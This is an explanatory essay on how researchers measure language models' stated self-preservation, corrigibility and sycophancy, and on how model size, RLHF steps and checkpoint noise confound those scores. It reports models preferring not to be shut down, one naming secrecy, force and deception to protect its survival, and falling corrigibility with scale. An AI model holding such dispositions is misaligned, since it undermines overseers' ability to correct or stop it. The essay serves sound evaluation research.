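# RLHF steps, model size and checkpoint noise in the stated dispositions of language models

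## How stated dispositions are measured and what was reported

A language model's stated disposition is the want or choice that its answers express when someone asks it about itself, for instance whether it would accept a permanent shutdown. AI safety researchers collect many such answers because a capable system that avoided shutdown, protected its present goals or gathered money and influence would be hard to control. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that answers expressing these dispositions became more common in larger models and in models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a text predictor into an assistant. Safety papers still cite the finding in 2026. However, size and RLHF are separate causes, and such answers can also become more common from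 one model to the next by chance.

A stated disposition is not evidence of behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve model set-ups from six laboratories predict their own conduct, such as how often they would drop a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with measured rates on nine evaluations. The average correlation was +0.04, close to zero. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but asking the same question about AI agents in general did just as well, at +0.28. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found an inconsistent relation between self-ratings and conduct, with negative correlations for several traits. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), who reused the 2022 questions in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, did not assume that a chat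 system has desires at all. They measured its statements for a practical reason, because a model's written reasoning may come to guide actions in the world and developers may set one model to supervise others.

### From base model to checkpoint

A base model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and repeated prediction produces a continuation. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A 52B model has 52 billion parameters. A base model has no fixed role, so it may continue a question with an answer, another question or the rest of an imagined web page.

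A chat-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further, by any method, to act as an assistant. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict example answers, without a reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF, which uses a reward, in two parts. Crowdworkers first compare pairs of texts, and a separate model learns from their choices to rate any text. An optimiser then adjusts the language model so that its output earns higher ratings. Anthropic's papers call the rating model a preference model, which Kundu and colleagues describe as a language model that assigns a numerical score to any question and response. Many developers run SFT before RLHF, as in the three-stage OpenAI procedure described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A difference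 between a base model and its chat-tuned version can therefore come from SFT, RLHF or both.

During RLHF, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the preference model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable. An RLHF step is one such update. The comparisons used to train the preference model may include no questions about shutdown. If so, any change in the model's answers about shutdown is a side effect of training for something else.

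Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and it matters which one they use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, scored its RLHF run every five steps on prompts from outside the training set and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Kundu and colleagues compared one of their models at 250 steps with others at 500, because by 500 steps that model had become evasive. All checkpoints from one training run share the same data order and the same random seed, which fixes the chance choices in the procedure. A second run of the same recipe with another seed ends with different weights and may give different answers.

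### One question, from prompt to score

The 2022 paper was novel because language models wrote most of its questions. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, an essay on the paper for general readers, explains the procedure. The researchers had a model write statements that a person with a given outlook would agree with, ran checks on the statements and asked people to confirm a sample. Many items are yes-or-no questions, and others offer lettered options. One yes-or-no item, reprinted by Kundu and colleagues, presents a statement about shaping politics and the economy to serve the model's own goals, and asks whether the model would say such a thing. "Yes" counts as the risky answer and "No" as the harmless one.

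An invented example of a lettered item is "The team that runs you will switch you off tonight and start a newer system tomorrow. Which do you prefer?", with the options (A) "That they keep me running" and (B) "That they go ahead". The item's writer marks A as the matching answer, the one that shows the disposition under test, which here is avoidance of shutdown. The researcher labels the question as a human's turn, then starts the assistant's turn with an opening bracket so that the natural next token is a letter. The researcher then reads the model's probabilities for that token, without needing the model to write anything. If these are 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, with the remaining 0.25 spread over the rest of the vocabulary, A's share of the probability on the two valid answers is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60.

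Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, computes the same ratio for shutdown scenarios on a small open model, after adding the probabilities of each letter with and without a space before it. He also presents each scenario twice, with the options in both orders, because models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. Suppose the options in the invented item are swapped, so that A now means accepting the shutdown, and the model gives A a probability of 0.48 and B 0.27. The share for staying on drops to 0.27 / 0.75 = 0.36. The average over the two orders is 0.48, so the apparent preference for staying on was mostly a bias toward the letter A. Option order also mattered in Davaripour's experiment, which tested a way to push the model's answers toward accepting shutdown. In each of the four scenarios where he succeeded,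 the answer changed in only one of the two orders.

Some researchers let the model write out its reply and then look for the answer letter in it. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses this method on the 2022 survival questions and excludes replies with no recognisable A or B. The method suits models that reason at length before they answer, but a single reply gives only a letter, not a probability.

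### Two ways of adding up the answers

A question set contains items, often about a thousand, that all probe one disposition. Let p be the probability of the matching answer on an item and q the probability of the other answer. Researchers combine the items into a single score in one of two ways.

- The matching rate is the share of items on which p is greater than q.
- The average probability is the mean of p over all items, or the mean of p / (p + q) if tokens other than the two answers are left out.

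If a model gives every matching answer a probability of 0.52 and every other answer 0.48, its matching rate is 100%, because the matching answer is always more probable. Its average probability is only 52%, which is close to chance. The average probability can also be higher than the matching rate. A model that gives the matching answer 0.95 on half of the items and 0.45 on the rest has a matching rate of 50% and an average probability of 70%.

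Perez and colleagues used the matching rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which includes 33 two-option questions on self-preservation, used the other rule, averaging the probability of the misaligned answer over random groups of ten questions. The average probability is closer to how often the model would give that answer if many replies were sampled from it. The matching rate depends on which answer is more probable, so it is much more sensitive near the midpoint. If a few more RLHF steps moved every item from 0.49 to 0.51, the average would rise by two percentage points and the matching rate would go from 0% to 100%. Real items have different probabilities, so the jump would be smaller, but a large change in the matching rate can still reflect a very small change in the model, whether lasting or temporary.

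A score of 50% is ambiguous because different behaviors can produce it. In Kundu and colleagues' study, two models that answered "No" to nearly all of the yes-or-no statements scored roughly 50%, because a person with the trait would accept some of the statements and reject others. Their longer replies showed that they were declining to express any preference. A model that guessed at random would get the same score.

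Kundu and colleagues note that most of the survival set's 953 questions have two options but some have more than one risky option, so random guessing picks the harmless answer only 45% of the time. A model that guessed would give a risky answer about 55% of the time, so a score slightly above 50% means little by itself. A change between two checkpoints on the same questions is less affected, since the baseline is the same for both. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* leaves out the questions with more than two options for its own test.

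### What the 2022 paper reported

The paper's defenders say that answers become more agentic as model size and RLHF steps increase, which is somewhat stronger than the specific results support. Agentic answers are those of a character that has its own goals and wants to keep them, pursue them and have the means to do so. Davaripour's more exact summary attributes the two best-known results to different causes. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and models with more RLHF expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Astral Codex Ten reports that power-seeking answers increased with size but only "sometimes" with RLHF, and that RLHF made the answers safer on at least one measure, the model's desire to copy itself.

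The design crossed model size with amount of RLHF. Astral Codex Ten lists seven sizes (810M, 1.6B, 3.5B, 6.4B, 13B, 22B and 52B parameters) but does not list the RLHF step counts. The main charts show size on the horizontal axis and a separate line for each amount of RLHF, so each point is one model at one checkpoint. The line for zero steps shows the base models, which answered under a prompt that only marked the human's and assistant's turns, without describing the assistant.

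A companion study from Anthropic provides a full grid of this kind, although its numbers cannot be substituted for those of the 2022 paper. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested eight model sizes, from 810M to 175B, at 50 RLHF steps and at every hundred from 100 to 1,000. This gave 88 checkpoints from eight RLHF runs, one per size. The group varied the step count because earlier work had found that the amount of RLHF could change personality, political and harm scores considerably at a fixed size.

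As Astral Codex Ten understands it, the RLHF in the 2022 paper rewarded helpfulness and left out the training against harmful answers that an assistant would normally receive. The grid therefore shows the effects of RLHF for helpfulness. When Kundu and colleagues asked a model trained only for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, force and deception. RLHF with a different reward could move the same answers the other way. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, further training with a preference model built on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity produced models that expressed much less interest in power and survival.

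Whose disposition the score describes was disputed from the start. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, argued that the answers belong to the "Assistant" character that the prompt calls up, and that the same network could play many other characters. Defenders of the paper largely accept this, but they worry that the character becomes more agentic as models grow and RLHF continues, whatever its relation to the underlying network. Astral Codex Ten adds that a faithful imitation of a dangerous character can also be dangerous. Both sides assume the trend is real. They have less to disagree about if it is partly noise, or if only one of the two supposed causes, model size and RLHF, produces it.

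### Size, amount of RLHF, or chance

There are three possible explanations for any rise in the grid, and each predicts a different pattern. The figures below are invented matching rates for the smallest and largest models at 0, 300 and 600 RLHF steps.

| Explanation | 810M model | 52B model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50%, 50%, 50% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| Amount of RLHF | 50%, 60%, 70% | 50%, 60%, 70% |
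| Chance | 52%, 47%, 55% | 49%, 56%, 51% |

If size is the cause, the line for zero RLHF steps climbs from small models to large ones, and the lines for higher step counts coincide with it. Larger base models would then be learning something from text that raises the scores, such as a fuller picture of how an AI in a story would answer. If the amount of RLHF is the cause, the zero-step line is flat, and the other lines sit above it in order of their step counts. If chance is the cause, the scores rise and fall with no consistent relation to model size or number of RLHF steps, and repeating the experiment with new random seeds gives a different pattern.

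Real grids can mix all of these, and it helps to write the mixture down. For a model with N parameters after t steps,

score(N, t) = b(N) + g(t) + h(N, t) + r(N) + c(N, t).

Here b(N) is the score of the base model, and g(t) is the amount that t steps of RLHF add at every size. The term h(N, t) covers any effect of RLHF that is stronger at some sizes than at others. The last two terms are random variation. Run-to-run variation, r(N), comes from the seed and data order of the RLHF run and affects every checkpoint after step zero. Checkpoint noise, c(N, t), differs from one checkpoint to the next and does not carry over to later checkpoints.

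The term h matters because the effect of RLHF may depend on model size. Astral Codex Ten interpreted the 2022 charts as showing that larger models mostly learned faster from their training, and that size had few strong effects of its own. If so, the lines would start close together for small models and spread apart as model size increases. It would then make little sense to ask what percentage of the rise is due to size, since neither size nor RLHF would have produced it alone.

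A grid with one run per size cannot separate the influence of model size on the effect of RLHF from run-to-run variation. If the 52B model's score climbs faster than the 22B model's, the reason may be its size or chance variation in its single run, and more checkpoints from the same run will not settle which. More checkpoints do help with checkpoint noise, which shows up as jumps between neighbouring step counts. Run-to-run variation is harder to detect because a run can drift smoothly in one direction and produce the same steady line as a real effect of RLHF. This variation may also differ across sizes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the procedure that the 2022 models followed, reports that smaller models were generally harder to keep stable during RLHF.

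Part of this difficulty does not apply to the zero-step line. Those models have had no RLHF, so g, h and r are all zero, and any slope reflects only the base models and chance variation in how each was trained.

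## How scores change with model size before any RLHF

On the self-preservation questions, scores at zero RLHF steps appear to rise with model size, but only at the largest sizes. One reader of the 2022 paper's charts estimated by eye that the smaller base models clustered tightly around 50% and that the 22B and 52B models scored about 60%. Because the paper used the matching rate, a ten-point rise means that the more probable answer switched on a net one question in ten.

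The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. If the chart covers the survival set of 953 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.3. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because language models wrote the questions and many of the questions are similar. The zero-step line also has only one base model at each size, which adds chance variation that more questions cannot reduce.

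The same reader suspected emergence, meaning a tendency that is absent in small models and appears above some size, and suggested that a much larger base model might reach 75% without RLHF. Only two models, at 22B and 52B, had raised scores, which is too few to support that projection. On this account, the score hardly changed between them even though the second is more than twice as large, so a plateau at 60% fits equally well.

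According to the paper's summary, quoted by Nostalgebraist, its base models showed similar tendencies to the RLHF models, but their results were almost always less extreme and closer to chance. This may not hold for every developer's models, since OpenAI's base models stayed much closer to 50% than Anthropic's on the sycophancy questions.

### The corrigibility dip

Some scores change direction as model size increases. The 2022 paper used several question sets to measure corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct or change it. One set asked whether the model would accept a new goal that was less helpful, honest and harmless than its current one. A reader of the charts noticed that acceptance dipped substantially for models of around 10^10.1 parameters. By 10^10.5 parameters, models with little RLHF had the highest scores on the chart, and those with a lot of RLHF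 were back at their earlier level.

The first figure is about 12.6 billion, which matches the 13B model. The second is about 32 billion, which lies between the 22B and 52B models, so the recovery took place somewhere across those two sizes. A researcher who had stopped at 13B would have concluded that larger models increasingly resist such changes, which the results for the 22B and 52B models contradict.

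Every 13B checkpoint was trained from the same 13B base model, so finding the dip both in lines with little RLHF and in lines with a lot is not independent confirmation. If chance in its original training left the base model with unusual answers to these questions, all the checkpoints trained from it could have kept them. In the formula for score(N, t), this effect would be part of b(N) at 13B and would therefore appear at every step count.

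The dip could also be a real effect of size. A refusal may reflect attachment to the current goal or disapproval of the new one, and a mid-sized model might recognise that the new goal is worse but not yet that the question is about accepting correction. This is conjecture, and one model per size is too few to tell such an effect from chance.

### Why a score can move when the disposition does not

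The simplest reason is that small base models may not follow the question format. Suppose that a model of a given size can make use of both the question and the lettered options on a fraction u of the items, and that on those items it favours the matching answer with frequency d. On the remaining items it does no better than a coin toss. Its matching rate is then

score = u × d + (1 − u) × 0.5.

If d is 0.70 at every size, a small model with u = 0.1 scores 52% and a large one with u = 0.5 scores 60%, so the score rises even though d stays the same. If d were 0.30, the same growth in u would lower the score from 48% to 40%.

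Better comprehension therefore moves a score away from 50% in the direction of d, and never across 50%. If only comprehension changed with model size, the lines would start together at 50% and spread out as models grow. The self-preservation chart fits this pattern, and so does the remark that base models were closer to chance. The reader who noticed the corrigibility dip also observed that most of the worrying trends began at around 10 billion parameters, as expected if smaller models were mostly guessing. The dip does not fit, because rising comprehension alone would produce a monotonic trend.

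A preference for one of the letters also distorts the matching rate. If a small model gives A the higher probability on every item, its matching rate equals the share of items whose matching answer is labeled A, which is 50% in a balanced set. As the preference for A weakens in larger models, the rate moves from that share toward whatever the content of the answers produces, which looks like an effect of size on the disposition.

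There is good evidence that letter and position preferences weaken with size. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how unevenly models of different scales perform across option labels, and concluded that larger models have significantly less of this bias. The favored position varies by model, so no single correction would suit all of them. On four-option questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and LLaMA series tended to pick the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward the last. Most of these are commercial assistants, and the base models of 2022 may have had different preferences.

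*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two possible biases: a model may favour "A" because that token is common in English text, or favour the last option because it read that one most recently. The study moved the correct answer through all four positions and found a bias in some models, including a tendency to avoid D. The average over the four arrangements was still very close to the original result, because the correct answers were already spread about evenly over the letters. Balancing a test set in this way prevents a letter preference from pushing the total above or below 50%, but the preference can still pull the total toward 50% and hide a real disposition.

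Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) interpret such habits more charitably in *Utility Engineering*, arguing that a model which always picks A is expressing indifference in a format with no option for it. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. On pairs where the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o leaned toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward B. They found that order effects were rarer in larger models, which they attribute to those models having more definite preferences. If they are right, the weakening of the letter habit is partly a real change in what the model's answers express. Averaging over both orders corrects for the habit under either interpretation.

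### The character in the prompt

A larger base model may also infer more from the word "Assistant". A member of the 2022 team explained that the prompt did not describe the assistant, so the resulting probabilities average over all the assistants the model might be imitating.

A larger model can score higher on self-preservation only because its estimate of who is speaking has changed. Suppose that a machine from a story about AI gives the self-preserving answer with probability 0.80, and that every other speaker who might carry the label, such as a clerk or a shop assistant, gives it with probability 0.50. A small model that misses the hint about machines puts no weight on the fictional machine and scores 50%. A larger model that puts one-third of its weight on the fictional machine scores 1/3 × 0.80 + 2/3 × 0.50 = 60%, even though each character's probability of giving that answer is the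 same as before.

This is the basis of Nostalgebraist's argument that the answers belong to the Assistant character. He added that a network able to imitate only agentic characters would predict text poorly, since not everyone who writes is agentic. He was not alarmed that a large model could portray an AI that resists shutdown, because any reasonably large model could also write a story about a robot that takes over the world. He did find it interesting that large models portray the Assistant this way. He thought the important question was whether the undesirable answers appear across nearly all the characters people might want a model to play, and testing one prompt could not settle this. The team member conceded that the paper had tested only one prompt and that others might give different results. He also agreed that it would have been more precise to attribute the behaviour to the model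 and the prompt together.

One of the 2022 question sets gives this argument some support. Scores on most of the self-knowledge sets rose with size and RLHF, but models became worse at recognising that they handled only text. The same team member thought that RLHF had mainly made models answer as a smart AI would. In conversation, some of them claimed to be superhuman at chess and excellent at classifying images, which fits some AI systems but not a text predictor. A reader pointed out that models' scores for knowing that they lacked internet access had risen, which playing a boastful character would not explain.

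Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2022 paper, was among the defenders who accepted much of this. When a commenter asked whether a model had expressed a preference or merely predicted the "correct" choice, he replied that it was very likely predicting. He was worried because the predictions moved consistently toward more agentic answers, although nobody had intended the RLHF to have that effect. He thought that answering in this way required the sort of capabilities that deception also requires. He also regarded keeping models from simulating a very agentic character as one of the best ways to use them safely, and the results suggested that current methods were failing to do so. One objection was that it is unclear what a non-agentic assistant would be if it must also be reliably helpful and honest.

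Hubinger's reply can hold even if the model has no desires of its own, but only if scores change consistently with model size. At zero RLHF steps, there is little evidence that they do. The self-preservation score rises at two of seven sizes, and on the corrigibility chart, the largest lightly trained models are more willing to accept a worse goal than any of the smaller ones.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

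Factual questions in the same format as the self-preservation items test comprehension. An item might ask which of two cities is the capital of France, with the same labels, lettered options and opening bracket before the answer. If accuracy on the factual items starts to rise above 50% at about the same model size as the self-preservation score, the smaller models were probably failing at the format. If the 3.5B model answers nearly all the factual items correctly but scores 50% on self-preservation, the format does not explain that score. The factual items should be about as long and as hard to read as the self-preservation items, because a model may understand a short question but not a long one.

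For yes-or-no items, the corresponding control is to reverse the statement, because a model with a stable disposition would then change its answer. A researcher would ask whether the model agrees that it wants to keep running, and separately whether it agrees that it is content to be switched off. Suppose it says "Yes" to 60% of the statements of each kind. The first kind alone would give a self-preservation score of 60%, but the second would give 40%. The average is 50%, so the model has shown only a habit of agreeing.

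Swapping the order of the answer options controls for a model's bias toward particular letters or positions. This matters most when comparing models of different sizes, because a bias that shrinks with size produces a trend in the scores, while a constant bias would only shift every score by the same amount. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work in which a preference for "A" persisted across 43 models after researchers randomised the order of the options. Randomising balances the preference across the set of answers without removing it from any one of them. *GYROval* also argues that neither telling a model about the randomisation nor asking it to reason first eliminates the bias, and that presenting every order is the only workable remedy when researchers can see a model's text but not its probabilities.

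*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found more benefit from reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt significantly reduced the bias in almost all the models it tested. Giving five examples without reasoning helped most models but made the bias worse in three, including the small Qwen3-1.7B and the very large DeepSeek-V3.2. This complicates tests of base models, where examples are the usual way to teach the format. Examples whose correct answers are unevenly distributed across the letters may help a model understand the format but also bias it toward particular letters.

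The last control is to remove or replace the Assistant label. The same question could be addressed to a speaker called "Librarian" or to an AI in a short story, or it could appear in a passage with no named speakers. If only the Assistant and the fictional AI give more self-preserving answers as model size increases, larger models have learned more about how such characters talk. If the rise appears in every version, Nostalgebraist's objection is much weaker. The control is imperfect because many items mention shutdown or retraining, which reveals that the speaker is a machine. Human speakers would need matching questions about dismissal or retirement.

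### Corrigibility in *Utility Engineering*

A later comparison of many more models found that corrigibility fell as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, used each model's ranking of outcomes to infer whether it would accept a new goal, rather than asking it directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. For each pair, they sampled ten answers in each order and used all 20 to estimate how often the model chose one outcome over the other.

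From these frequencies the group fitted a utility for every outcome, which is a number that places it on a scale from less to more preferred. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% when the two means are equal and approaches 100% as the mean of x rises above that of y.

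The corrigibility test adds outcomes in which the model's preference between two of the original outcomes is reversed in the future. The severity of a reversal is the difference between the two original utilities. For example, if a model rates a cure for a disease at 2.0 and a coffee mug at −0.5, a future in which it prefers the mug is a reversal of severity 2.5. Reversing a preference between outcomes rated 0.2 and 0.1 has a severity of 0.1. The group then fitted utilities for the reversals and correlated them with severity to get the corrigibility score. The score is negative when the model assigns lower utility to more severe reversals, and near zero when severity makes no difference.

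Corrigibility scores tended to fall with scale across models, with a correlation of −0.64 in the version of the paper that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS. Scale therefore accounts for about 41% of the variation in the scores (the square of the correlation). The researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Not every score moved in a worrying direction, as more capable models were less favourable to outcomes that gave them coercive power (a correlation of −0.636), and their liking for non-coercive power hardly varied with scale.

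"Scale" here means accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, not parameter count. By this measure, the group ranks the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 below the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. MMLU also uses lettered options, so a model that handles that format badly will rank low in scale whatever its size. The format problem can therefore affect both quantities in the correlation.

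The paper's main text mentions 18 open and 5 proprietary models, while its appendix lists 33, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several generations of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. All 33 are chat models, so the result is not direct evidence about b(N), the score of a base model. The models also differ in developer, year, training text and the method used to turn a base model into an assistant. Those with high MMLU scores are mostly newer, and their developers may have trained them more heavily on how an assistant should talk about itself. The seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on the list, from 0.5B to 72B, would make a cleaner comparison, although they too are chat models.

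Measurement error could also produce some of the decline. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.756), so the utilities of weaker models are noisier. The corrigibility score is a correlation between severities and utilities, and noise in either pulls it toward zero. Suppose every model has a true score of −0.50. If only 30% of the variation in the measured severities and in the measured utilities is real, the observed score is −0.50 × √(0.30 × 0.30) = −0.15. If 90% is real, it is −0.45. Corrigibility would then seem to fall as models improved, even if their attitude to being changed stayed the same. But independent noise cannot turn a negative score into a positive one, so clearly positive scores in weak models would point to a real difference.

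More recently, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) questioned in *Incoherent Values?* whether preferences become more coherent with scale. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements in both option orders. A coherent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. The test is strict, since even one small drop in how often the model chooses a more attractive version counts as a failure. Without reasoning, the share of comparisons that passed was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised all three figures, but Mini was still ahead, at 74.3% against 58.6% for the full model.

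The older measure of coherence, the accuracy with which fitted utilities predict new choices, no longer separates small models from large ones either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven recent models in four narrow domains, such as countries and policies. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B reached an average accuracy of 0.936, against 0.934 for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. If their utilities for preference reversals were equally precise, a corrigibility test comparing these two models would largely avoid the noise problem, though the models would still differ in developer and training.

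## What a count of RLHF steps measures

An RLHF step is one update of a model's weights. Some updates are much larger than others, so two models at the same step count may have moved very different distances from their starting points. Developers also start counting at different points, sometimes from a model that is already an assistant. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as in the 2022 grid, that 500 steps is the same amount of training for every model or that zero steps means no assistant training.

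### How far one step moves a model

The learning rate is a number that scales every update, and developers choose it themselves. A toy model shows how much depends on it. Suppose the model has one adjustable quantity, the log-odds of answering A rather than B, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The preference model scores A higher than B by a fixed gap. Each step then raises the log-odds by

learning rate × p × (1 − p) × reward gap,

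which is the direction in which the expected reward grows fastest. If p starts at 50% and the reward gap is 1, a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 bring p to 56%. A hundred steps at a rate of 0.1 bring it to 87%.

In real training, the optimiser estimates each update from a batch of sampled answers, and the batch size is the number of answers in it. A run of 500 steps uses 32,000 answers at a batch size of 64 and 512,000 at a batch size of 1,024. Smaller batches give noisier estimates, so each update partly undoes earlier ones.

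How far each RLHF step moves a model also depends on the model's size. Developers often set a different learning rate for each size, and even a shared rate would not move a small and a large network equally far. This may be why larger models seemed to Astral Codex Ten to learn faster in the 2022 charts, the pattern that h(N, t) represents. If the only difference was that each step moved the larger models further, they had in effect received more RLHF by the same step count, and a small model might look the same after enough additional steps.

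### Distance from the starting model

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, however many steps that took. For a given prompt,

KL = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing that answer, and π₀(y) is the starting model's. In practice, a researcher samples answers from the trained model, works out how much more probable each one has become, and averages the logarithms over many prompts. KL is zero if the two models give identical probabilities.

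For written answers, the logarithms add up over tokens. If the trained model makes each token of a typical 200-token answer 1.05 times as probable as before, the KL is about 9.8, although no single word choice has changed much. KL figures are therefore comparable only if the prompts and answer lengths are similar.

The table follows the toy model through four training runs, all starting from p = 50%.

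| Learning rate | Reward gap | Steps | Final p | KL | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 56% | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 87% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 87% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 500 | 87% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The two runs of 100 steps differ almost fortyfold in KL. Three of the rows end with the same model, after 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, and have the same KL. Their reward gained is not the same, because the preference model in the last row spreads its scores twice as widely. Reward is a sensible horizontal axis for checkpoints trained against one preference model, but it can't be compared across different preference models.

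Many recipes also subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward, to keep the model near its starting point. With a penalty of 2 per unit of KL and a reward gap of 1, the toy model settles at 62%. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches that level by step 1,000 and stays there for another 9,000 steps. A flat line over the later steps can therefore mean that the penalty has stopped the model from moving, rather than that further optimisation would leave the behaviour unchanged.

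*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that KL rises monotonically during RL training. Replacing steps with KL on a chart of one run therefore changes the spacing of the checkpoints but not their order, so a score that dips and recovers over steps will also do so over KL. The replacement matters most when a chart compares several runs, as the 2022 grid does with its seven model sizes.

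The study also separated the score that the optimiser was chasing from the actual reward that this score was meant to predict. In RL, the actual reward followed the curve

R = d × (α − γ log d), with d = √KL,

where α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The curve climbs, peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and then falls, because the model increasingly exploits errors in the preference model. Larger models gained less actual reward from the optimisation, yet they reached the peak at about the same KL as smaller ones. This is some evidence that equal KL is a fairer match between sizes than equal reward.

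The square root appears because KL grows slowly at first: doubling a small change to the model roughly doubles the reward gained but quadruples the KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives bounds with the same square root and concludes that the KL a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the effective number of comparisons per prompt. The curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of reward, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of KL.

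KL is also an imperfect measure, because it counts movement in any direction, including random drift, and does not show which answers changed. A model's answers to recipe requests can change a lot while its answers to questions about shutdown hardly change. Measuring KL on the shutdown questions would be partly circular, because any change in the score requires some change in the answers to them. For a grid like the 2022 one, the best measure of dose is probably KL on ordinary prompts, which is independent of the score on the vertical axis.

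### What zero steps meant in 2022

A forum reader doubted that the "0 steps" models were base models. For its RLHF procedure, the 2022 paper cites *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which the starting model may already have gone through context distillation. In this technique, developers place a long prompt before each question, record the model's probabilities, and then train the model to reproduce them without the prompt. The prompt in that earlier work consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.

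If the 2022 team had started from such a model, a zero-step score of 60% on self-preservation at 52B could reflect what a large model had inferred about the polite assistant, and b(N) would no longer be the score of a model trained only on text. The reader was thinking mainly of sycophancy, which would be much less surprising in a model that had learned to imitate a character who is always agreeable.

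Nostalgebraist asked Ethan Perez, the paper's lead author, about context distillation. Perez replied that the paper used none, "and none before RLHF". The paper also describes its zero-step models as pretrained language models, so "zero RLHF steps" very likely means a plain pretrained model.

Step zero means something else in other studies. Kundu and colleagues started three RL runs from a model that had already received 250 steps of RLHF for helpfulness. They warn in a footnote that step x in one part of their paper is step 250 + x in one of their charts. A reader who missed the footnote could mistake a partly trained assistant for a base model and underestimate the effect of RLHF by whatever the first 250 steps contributed.

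### One chart, several readings

People can easily disagree about the effect of RLHF steps in the 2022 paper's sycophancy chart. Each question in this test opens with a short biography in which the user reveals an opinion, and the score is the rate at which the model's answers match that opinion. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the result in two ways. Near the beginning, it says that RLHF increases sycophancy in Anthropic's models, but its discussion of related work says that RLHF does not reduce sycophancy and only sometimes increases it.

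Nostalgebraist's post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* describes the same chart as showing a dramatic rise with model size that is "largely independent of RLHF steps". *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites the 2022 paper as evidence that sycophancy exists before any assistant training.

Another forum reader went through the chart line by line and found that, at the largest size, the base model and the preference model were the least sycophantic, with no particular trend across the models with RLHF. At 22B, sycophancy if anything fell as steps increased. In a passage that Nostalgebraist quotes, Perez and colleagues wrote that sycophancy was similar at all the step counts, including zero. They added that RLHF does not train sycophancy away and may give models an incentive to keep it.

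These descriptions can nearly all be true of one grid, because each depends on a different comparison. The following matching rates are invented.

| Model | 0 steps | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52B | 88% | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| 22B | 80% | 78% | 77% | 76% |

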